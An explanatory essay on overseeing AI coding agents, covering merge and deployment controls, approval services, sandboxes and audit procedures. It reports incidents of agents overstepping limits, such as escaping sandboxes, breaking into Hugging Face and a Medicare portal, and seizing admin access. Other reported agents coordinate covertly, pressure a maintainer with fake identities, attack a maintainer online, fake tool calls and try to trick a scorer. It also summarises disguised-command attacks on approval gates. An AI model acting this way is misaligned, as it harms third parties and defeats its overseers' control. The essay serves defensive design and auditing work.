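People still review some of this work. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that they review every change request for Scion itself, but "examine the intent of the change as opposed to reading every line". That covers only the team's own system, not all 30,000 daily merges. In the billing example, a reviewer of intent would ask whether invoices should add charges before rounding, and rely on the tests to show that the code does so. This reviewer could catch a change that nobody wanted,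 but would probably miss a discount hidden in a reasonable-looking change.

Scion clients keep only a limited cache of the history instead of Git's full copy, and the server does the committing and merging. An agent has no complete local history to rewrite, but there are also fewer copies to check the server's history against, so sending the latest hash to an outside party becomes more important.

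Few companies are likely to need such a system yet. GitLab reports that its customers pushed code 50% more often over the past year, far less than a twelvefold increase. Anthropic expects other companies to reach similar limits within 6 to 12 months, though it sells the agents that would cause the problem.

### What to record at deployment

When the tests come after the merge, the merge record can't show that a change passed them, so the company has to collect that evidence for each deployment. At 30,000 merges a day, an hourly deployment would contain about 1,250 changes. Its record should include at least the following.

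| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the code, and a hash of the program built from it | Shows what customers are running |
| Every change since the last deployment, with its author, the person who requested it and any reviews | Connects the program to the people and agents behind it |
| Test results for that exact version, from a system the author agents can't write to | A pass on an earlier version doesn't cover the combined code |
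| The version of the tests, and any changes to them | A change may have weakened its own test |
| Failed tests that somebody waived, and the reason | Separates an exception from an oversight |
| The rule or person that allowed the deployment | Shows who is answerable for it |

When a test fails, the company has to find out which of the 1,250 changes caused the failure. A program can test the version halfway through the list, work out which half contains the fault, and repeat. If a single change is responsible, 11 runs are enough. The record should show which change the company removed or repaired, because main's history will still contain the original merge.

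Separation of duties now depends on the deployment step. If an agent can write product code and also edit the deployment tests or the rule for releasing a new version, it controls both the code and the check on that code.

Some changes, such as edits to workflows and agents' instruction files, take effect without a deployment. A company that tests after merging should still require approval before merging changes to these files. Other agents may also build on faulty code before the tests finish.

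### Monperrus's case against human review

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. He makes three claims:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to sharing knowledge within a team, faster and more cheaply than people.
2. Having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. People approve plausible code that they can't realistically check, and the queue grows as the agents speed up.
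3. Review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. That cost stays the same while agents leave fewer defects for people to find.

The second claim is the strongest. It fits the evidence that reviewers with more pull requests approve more of them without comment, and that people often miss defects when the tests pass.

The first claim needs better evidence than Monperrus gives. He presents no new data and relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can fix problems people have already reported, whereas a reviewer has to find unreported ones. He also cites research that compares AI review comments with human ones, but good comments don't show how many defects the AI missed. His third claim also depends on that number. He calls agent reviews "deterministic", although a language model can give different verdicts on the same code.

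Monperrus's proposal is more moderate than his title suggests. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer legally. They would also step in when the reviewing agent is uncertain. This safeguard is weak because an agent may miss a problem without being uncertain. Monperrus notes that a model may silently approve a change where a person would express doubt.

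It is therefore safer to decide in advance which changes need human review, based on what they can affect. cubic's *Auto approval* describes a setting that stops an AI reviewer from approving changes to sensitive files, however good they look. At the billing company, human review would be required for changes that affect payments, credentials, the deletion of customer data, or the agents' own permissions and instructions.

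Willison (2026) quotes members of the Claude Code team, who say that asking "did a human read the code?" is an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That is fair for ordinary changes, and a test on last month's invoices may well catch more billing errors than a tired reader. But the Scion engineers, who rate Claude as better than themselves at writing code, very often had to tell it "no" because agents sometimes broke core constraints of the system. Their experience is more convincing as evidence that people are still needed for design decisions because they work for the company that sells Claude.

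Monperrus argues that a related concern, ethics and accountability, should be addressed through the software's requirements and monitoring after deployment rather than in the review of each change. Monitoring may reveal a hidden discount, but only after customers have received the wrong invoices.

Having people review only the critical changes is also feasible. If 1% of 30,000 daily changes needed human review, those 300 changes would take 50 hours at ten minutes each, or the full working day of six or seven people.

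## Actions that never pass through a merge

Those six or seven people would see only the changes that agents propose to merge, because a merge gate controls the state of a branch. While working on a change, an agent also runs commands, reads secrets, calls live services and sends messages, none of which requires a reviewer's approval. In the billing example, the agent might open the real customer database at 10:06 to find an invoice with the rounding error. If it ran an update there instead of a search, it would change a customer's balance an hour and a half before Engineer B approved anything.

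Even before a merge, opening a pull request can also notify everyone who follows the repository, start automated workflows and publish a preview of a website. In a public repository, anyone can read the pull request immediately.

### Which actions can wait, and which nobody can undo

The right control for an action depends on whether it can wait for approval, how much of its effect an approver can see beforehand, and whether anyone can reverse it.

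| Action | Can it wait? | What an approver can see first | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge code | Yes | The diff and test results | Yes, but not what the code did in the meantime |
| Change customer records | Yes | The affected rows, before and after | Usually, from a backup |
| Change cloud settings | Yes | A list of what the change would create, alter or delete | Settings yes, deleted data perhaps not |
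| Pay someone | Yes | The recipient and amount | Only if the recipient or the bank cooperates |
| Send an email or post in public | Yes | The full text and the audience | No |
| Read a secret | Yes | Which secret, and the stated purpose | No, but the company can replace the secret |
| Run a command while working | Rarely | The command, but often not everything it will do | Yes, if it affects only a disposable machine |

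Code suits an approval step unusually well. Email is easy to preview but impossible to recall, so it has to be approved before it is sent. Commands are the hardest case, because an agent may run hundreds in a session and a reviewer can tell little about what a script does from its name.

### Three pull requests that nobody merged

In February 2026 an agent opened a pull request in Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed it. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh. Shambaugh explains in his second post about the episode, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, that Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had written up this task so beginners could learn from it. The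 maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding.

Pull-request permissions kept the agent's code out of Matplotlib but did not control what it published on its blog. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

Shambaugh couldn't tell whether a person had prompted the attack. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, according to a post by Shambaugh that is copied on the Longterm Wiki. The operator had run the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts to keep personal data from leaking, but this did not protect Shambaugh. The operator had also switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did. An auditor would therefore get only part of the record from each company. The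 agent kept running for six days after the attack. Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse the agent's code, but only the operator could have required approval before it published anything.

The second case comes from *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the model companies' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the most serious sequence, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

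Approvals from invented outsiders wouldn't normally count, since outsiders lack write access, but the fake identities could still pressure someone whose approval did count. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The maintainer's refusal didn't stop the agent's other actions. The agent sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and it tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read them. One agent also left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used.

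AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no resulting real-world harm. These counts don't show how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the rules. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

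In the third case, opening the pull request was itself the forbidden act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that found an improvement for a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then opened the pull request.

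OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that another company's model submitted. The leak was a training method and arguably benefited the contest, but closing the pull request would also have been too late if the leak had been a customer list.

### Proposing, approving and executing other actions

A company can extend the pull-request arrangement to other actions by taking the credential away from the agent, as GitHub's safe outputs do for pull requests. Suppose a version of the billing code ignored refunds for a week, and the company now owes 312 customers a total of $8,940. The agent works out the amounts, and the payments go through like this:

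1. The agent submits a structured request that lists each customer, the amount and the original invoice. It can read the billing records but has no payment credential.
2. A separate service does a dry run, which works out what the request would do without doing it. The preview shows 312 payments, the total, the largest payments, and any customer who appears twice.
3. The service computes a hash of the complete request. A person in the finance team reads the preview and approves that hash, using a login that the agent can't reach.
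4. The service, which holds the payment credential, checks that the request still has the same hash and that nobody has used the approval before.
5. It makes the payments. Each has a unique number, so a retry after a lost connection doesn't pay a customer twice.
6. It logs the request, the preview, the approver and the result of each payment.

The service has to generate the preview. If the agent wrote it, the finance team might approve a harmful request because the preview made it look harmless.

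Dry runs work differently for each kind of action. A database can often run an update provisionally, report which rows changed, and then cancel it, but cancelling won't recall any emails the update caused another system to send. For cloud settings, the widely used tool Terraform can save a plan of everything it would create, change or delete, and apply that plan later. For an email, the preview is the message itself, and the approver should check the recipients and attachments as carefully as the wording. A company can also process a large batch in stages, paying ten customers first and the other 302 after somebody has checked the results.

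### A test on 313 cases

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a similar arrangement for commands and file changes on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. If the person doesn't answer, that counts as a refusal. An executor rechecks the approval and carries out the action. An auditor periodically reviews the append-only log. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log.

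The agent can submit either a command or a structured request that names the operation, the full file path and the arguments. The structured form helps because there are many ways to write the same command, and a rule that matches one may miss another.

Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were missing. An early version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could get approval for a file and then swap in a different one. An approval on GitHub that stays valid after a new commit has the same weakness. Of seven variations on this attack, two deleted a decoy file before the fix, and none ran after it. Another version let an agent reuse an old approval.

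The 313 test cases included 54 harmless tasks and 122 commands that disguised a forbidden action to get it past the rules. Five of those commands could never have run, which left 117.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted, out of 117 | Harmless tasks refused, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full architecture | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
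| Full architecture and a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

These figures measure only the automatic rules and the sandbox, because Jing counts every referral to a person as approved. It does so on the cautious assumption that the agent might be approving its own requests. An independent approver could have stopped more of the attacks.

The sandbox, which limits where programs can write files, stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that got past everything else. Jing reports this and warns against crediting the architecture for stopping those 27.

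The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran the relevant attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates agree mostly by luck, because the five attacks the model predicted would succeed were not the five that did. One of the real successes deleted a file outside the permitted area without any warning. There is stronger evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran 88 attacks both with and without it, and 45 succeeded only when it was off, while none succeeded only when it was on.

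The system also refused six harmless tasks. The policy gate had allowed all six, but they failed when the executor tried to run them because the sandbox permitted writing in fewer places than the gate did. Matching the two lists of permitted locations might prevent some of these refusals. With only 54 tasks, the true refusal rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

Jing also let three models decide for themselves, with an instruction to get explicit approval before doing anything dangerous. By Jing's count, Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. This comparison is unfair to the models, because Jing counted asking for confirmation as permitting the attack, even though the models had been told to ask. Their inconsistency is a better reason not to rely on an instruction, because all five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of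 the time, depending on the model.

The tests also showed that the log lost entries, without any error message, when several processes wrote to it at the same time. It lost 9.7% of entries with two processes and 31.3% with eight. Making the processes take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. A company that runs several agents should test for this, since its log may look complete when only one agent is running.

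Jing is an independent researcher, the paper is a preprint, and all the tests ran on one computer. None of them included agents working together to get around the controls. In one test without the sandbox, two of the attacks reached the working installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing noticed and restored.

### Too many requests, and previews that go out of date

An approval step is useful only if the approver reads the requests. If an agent makes 300 requests a day and each takes 20 seconds to judge, reviewing them takes 100 minutes, and an engineer with five agents would spend more than eight hours a day on approvals. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, expect most developers to choose "allow all" eventually. They give no measurements to support this judgement, but it fits the evidence from code review,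 where reviewers with twice as many pull requests approved more of them without comment.

As with code, a company can let low-risk actions through automatically. But if it allows refunds of up to $20 without approval, an agent could pay out the same $8,940 in 447 payments of $20, so the service should limit the daily total as well as each payment. Grouping related actions also makes them easier to judge, because an approver who gets one request for 312 refunds, rather than 312 separate requests, can see the total and spot any unusual refund.

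OpenAI describes a broader form of this problem, in which each step looks acceptable but the sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. In one example, a model trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem got around a scanner that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause the session until the user reviews it.

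OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier failures. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no figures. One of the misses was a command to stop every process the model could stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out, so "low-severity" seems to understate the risk.

A preview that was accurate when the approver read it at 14:00 may be out of date by the time the service acts at 16:00. In the refund example, a support worker might repay one of the customers by hand at 15:00. The request and its hash would be unchanged, so the check in step 4 would pass and the customer would get the money twice.

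To prevent this, the service can attach conditions to each action, such as "pay this refund only if the invoice is still unpaid", and check them immediately before acting. Terraform similarly rejects a saved plan if its record of the cloud settings has changed since the plan was made. Approvals should also expire, within minutes for fast-changing data. If a condition fails, the service should produce a new preview and request approval again. Because this adds to the approver's work, the service should stop only the affected payment and let the other 311 go ahead.

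An up-to-date preview doesn't make an action reversible. A company can sometimes allow time to undo one, for example by marking records as deleted for 30 days before erasing them, or by holding outgoing email for ten minutes. Where it can't, requiring a second approver is more reasonable than it would be for a code change that one command can revert.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Nobody can sensibly approve each command an agent runs while it builds and tests code. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that doing so would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. They also reject lists of forbidden commands, because agents find other ways to get the same result. Their open-source system, Terok, lets the agent run whatever it likes in a place where the consequences are limited. It has four parts:

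- **Container.** Each task runs in an isolated environment, away from the developer's files.
- **Firewall.** The agent can't connect to any outside address unless it is on a list or the developer allows it.
- **Git gateway.** The agent pushes to a local copy of the repository, and a person decides what to forward to the real one.
- **Credential vault.** Passwords and keys stay outside the container. When the agent contacts a permitted service, a proxy adds the real key on the way out.

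Because the vault hides the key from the agent, a deceived agent can't send the key to an outsider, but it can still use the service. If the key is for payments, the agent can still pay people through the proxy, so the proxy would also need an approval step.

The firewall has a similar gap. It permits connections by address, so an agent allowed to download a library from GitHub may also be able to post there. AISI gave its agents internet access to download tools and didn't anticipate that one would use it to contact real people. Terok's gateway narrows the gap for Git itself because the agent doesn't need to reach the real repository. The firewall also prompts the developer about new addresses, which could cause the same fatigue as approving commands. Vyskočil and colleagues describe what each part should prevent but don't report testing how well it does so.

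AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation. It is building finer network controls, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. In July, its general security monitoring flagged the activity three days after it began.

A sandbox can also fail, as OpenAI's did after an hour of effort by the model, so it is safest to keep anything valuable out of it. The billing agent can reproduce a rounding error with invented customers and invoices, without a payment credential or email account. Its network access can be limited to the model, the Git gateway and an internal store of approved libraries. If it breaks out of the container, it still has no key to the customer database.

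## How an auditor reconstructs an agent's work

When a sandbox, an approval step or a merge gate fails, somebody has to work out what the agent did, who allowed it and what needs repairing. No single system holds all the evidence, so the auditor joins records from several of them, in this order:

1. List every merge and every outside action in the period, using the systems where they took effect.
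2. Recompute the log's hash chain and compare it with a hash that somebody saved elsewhere at the time.
3. Match the platforms' events to the log's entries, and the log's entries to the platforms' events.
4. Attribute each action to an agent, a session and the person who delegated the task.
5. Select the cases to read.
6. Read them, along with whatever the agent had read before it acted.
7. Revert bad changes, revoke the credentials involved and repair what a revert can't.

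### One merge, step by step

Suppose an auditor examines the billing company's activity in September, which included 2,400 merges and 310 payments, emails and database changes. One merge gave a single customer a hidden discount that nobody has discovered yet. The table shows that merge at each step of the procedure.

| Step | Records joined | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | GitHub's merge events and the commits on main | Engineer B's account merged commit e5a2 at 02:14 on 22 September |
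| 2. Check | The harness's log and a hash saved on another machine at 03:00 that night | The hashes agree, so nobody has changed the entries since 03:00 |
| 3. Match | GitHub's events and the log's entries, by commit, account and time | Session 5297 pushed e5a2 at 02:11; session 5301 approved it at 02:13 and merged it at 02:14 |
| 4. Attribute | The session list, the task tickets and the list of credentials | 5297 was updating tax rates for Engineer A; 5301 was a review agent that Engineer B had left running with B's login |
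| 5. Select | The task, the changed files and the time from push to approval | A tax task changed the price file, and approval took two minutes |
| 6. Read | The diff, both transcripts and a bug report that 5297 opened at 02:04 | The change gives customer 2207 a 15% discount, which an outsider's comment on the bug report had asked for |
| 7. Repair | The deployment record, the invoices and the credentials | Which invoices to correct, which login to revoke and which other sessions opened the same bug report |

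The list in step 1 has to come from GitHub, the payment service and the mail gateway. If the auditor took it from the agent's log, it would omit any actions missing from that log. The list should also include changes to the branch rules, since an agent may have removed a rule before merging.

In step 3, the commit's fingerprint is a much better key than the time, because clocks differ and systems record times in different zones. A GitHub event without a log entry may be the work of a person, or of an agent whose harness wasn't logging. A log entry without a GitHub event may be a request that failed or one that never happened. The auditor adds both kinds of gap to the list of cases to read.

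This merge would pass the gate test if the auditor had only GitHub's records, just as the merges that agents approved at Bashi AI did. Even with the harness's log, the auditor has to ask what Engineer B knew about the approval.

The auditor should copy the evidence before repairing anything, since a clean-up can destroy it. The auditor should also revoke the login before reverting the change, or the review agent could approve the same change again.

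### How many merges to read

A program can do the first four steps for every merge, but reading takes a person's time, so the auditor has to choose which changes to read. A random sample works well for common problems. If 1% of changes are bad, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no bad changes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the sample will contain at least one about 95% of the time.

Now suppose one change in 30,000 is bad, which would be one a day at Anthropic's volume. The same sample of 300 would have about a 1% chance of including it (1 − (29,999/30,000)³⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to read 28,500 of the day's 30,000 changes.

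Both figures assume that the reader recognises every bad change they see. In the experiment described earlier, programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects. If readers recognise bad changes at only that rate, the 95% figure falls to 69%.

A single rare change, such as a merge that copies the customer database to an outsider, can do more damage than a hundred rounding errors, and a random sample will almost certainly miss it. The auditor also needs to select cases by their features: changes to payments, credentials or workflows, approvals within minutes, files unrelated to the task, and events that failed to match in step 3. Suppose these rules select 600 of the 30,000 changes and have an 80% chance of including a seriously bad one. A random sample of 600 would have a 2% chance of including it.

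That 80% is my assumption, and a company would have to plant some bad changes to measure its own rate. Anyone who knows the rules can also try to avoid triggering them, so a small random sample is still worth reading. Where a program can test for a problem, such as a merge without a valid approval, it should test every merge every night. That test then doesn't depend on a sample, and the company learns of a failure the next morning instead of at the next audit.

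### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a known software flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages in Artifactory, the program that supplied them with software packages, and to reach the internet through it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they used Hugging Face credentials exposed online, got into the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

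The two companies established the connection by matching their records, which gave them much stronger evidence than either company's logs alone. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

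OpenAI then let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had two main records:

- **The message board.** OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. (The agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries.)
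- **The transcripts.** They had about 1,300, each covering one agent's run and including the model's written reasoning. Many were millions of words or parts of words long.

From these they estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators nearly had to work from a very incomplete set of transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested the set by picking random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one, but they usually couldn't find it. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

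OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board, and supplied 1,196. In a new test on 100 random messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely agent. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but that these transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of the activity because many had gaps. An auditor without a second record like the board couldn't have measured how much was missing.

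The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. The estimates agreed well with known times in most cases, but they would have been unnecessary if the harness had recorded the time in every entry.

No one could read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, so the auditors gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in free credits. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. One search, for agents that considered telling a human about the attack, found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents did tell a human. If five of the transcripts contained such an example, a random sample of 30 would have had only about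 an 11% chance of including at least one.

### What stayed uncertain

The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

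About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had faked. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all obvious small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. I find it hard to reconcile this with the faked tool calls unless the transcripts came from different logs.

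The board's contents might have changed too. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. The investigators found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but found no attempt that succeeded. If OpenAI had saved a hash of the board somewhere else every night, the investigators could have checked whether the contents had been altered.

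*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* covers only 26 June to 13 July and leaves out OpenAI's safeguards, its response and any other targets. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get.

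### The Medicare portal

The second case is about how long it took anyone to look. In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in an internal test. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct most of what followed. The break-in happened on 18 June in UTC, the time standard most logs use, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

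| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
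| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

The agent's action went undiscovered for about 54 days. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing billions of past model runs. The evidence must therefore have been in OpenAI's records all along.

Another month passed before OpenAI told the agency. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* says OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, but a company can send a warning before it finishes checking. In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same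 day it found the credentials.

The case also shows why an auditor should list all of an agent's actions on outside systems before examining any of them. OpenAI's review found activity on several Australian government sites, and Mynavi News names three other systems that may have been affected. An investigation limited to the Medicare portal would have missed them.

OpenAI says it now monitors models live during tests. It told an Australian parliamentary committee that this had let it report another improper access, to the government of New South Wales, within 48 hours. According to Infobae, Australia plans to make such reports compulsory.

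### Actions, motives and harm prevented

Logs are good evidence of what an agent did, in what order and with which credentials, if they are complete and a second record agrees. In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI reported that the model had made the server carry out its instructions without a password, read parts of internal files, and created a small test file. OpenAI also wrote that it "found no evidence" of access to patient records. That claim is weaker than its account of what the model did, because it depends on how complete OpenAI's logs were. The agency can compare it with the portal's own logs, if it still has them from June.

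Motive is much harder to establish. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its August report. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, because many already thought their tasks were impossible. They could read the agents' written reasoning, but AI readers had picked most of the passages they saw, and such reasoning may not fully explain why a model acts.

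A better test would be to run the same model again under different conditions. METR wants outside investigators to be able to do this and to analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Claims that a control would have prevented harm are weaker still. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert is only useful if someone acts on it. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, and the staff decided the test could continue. A second alert on 5 July led them to a serious compromise of Artifactory. They took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it, and the tests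 resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems.

### What is left to reverse

On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found that key among material the earlier ones had left behind, and used it to give themselves administrator access again. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Removing accounts isn't enough if an agent can make new ones, so staff also have to replace any key that can create credentials and search for copies of it.

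Code in a pull request can also run before anyone rejects it. During the attack, agents opened a draft pull request in one of Hugging Face's private repositories. It was closed without being merged, but opening it had already started a workflow that ran their code.

Some actions can't be reversed, no matter how quickly someone notices them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request, and then couldn't undo the removal. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could fix the portal and delete the test file, but the data had already been read. Earlier notice would still have helped, because the portal had a flaw that let in anyone who found it, and Services Australia's staff didn't see OpenAI's warning until 84 days after the break-in.

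The cost of delay is easier to calculate at the billing company. If customer 2207 normally pays $1,000 a day, the hidden discount costs the company $150 a day. An auditor who finds it the next morning has one invoice to correct. After 84 days the company is short $12,600, the customer may refuse to pay the difference, and other changes may depend on the altered price file. If the harness deletes transcripts after 30 days, the auditor also can't find out which bug report the agent read or which other agents read it.
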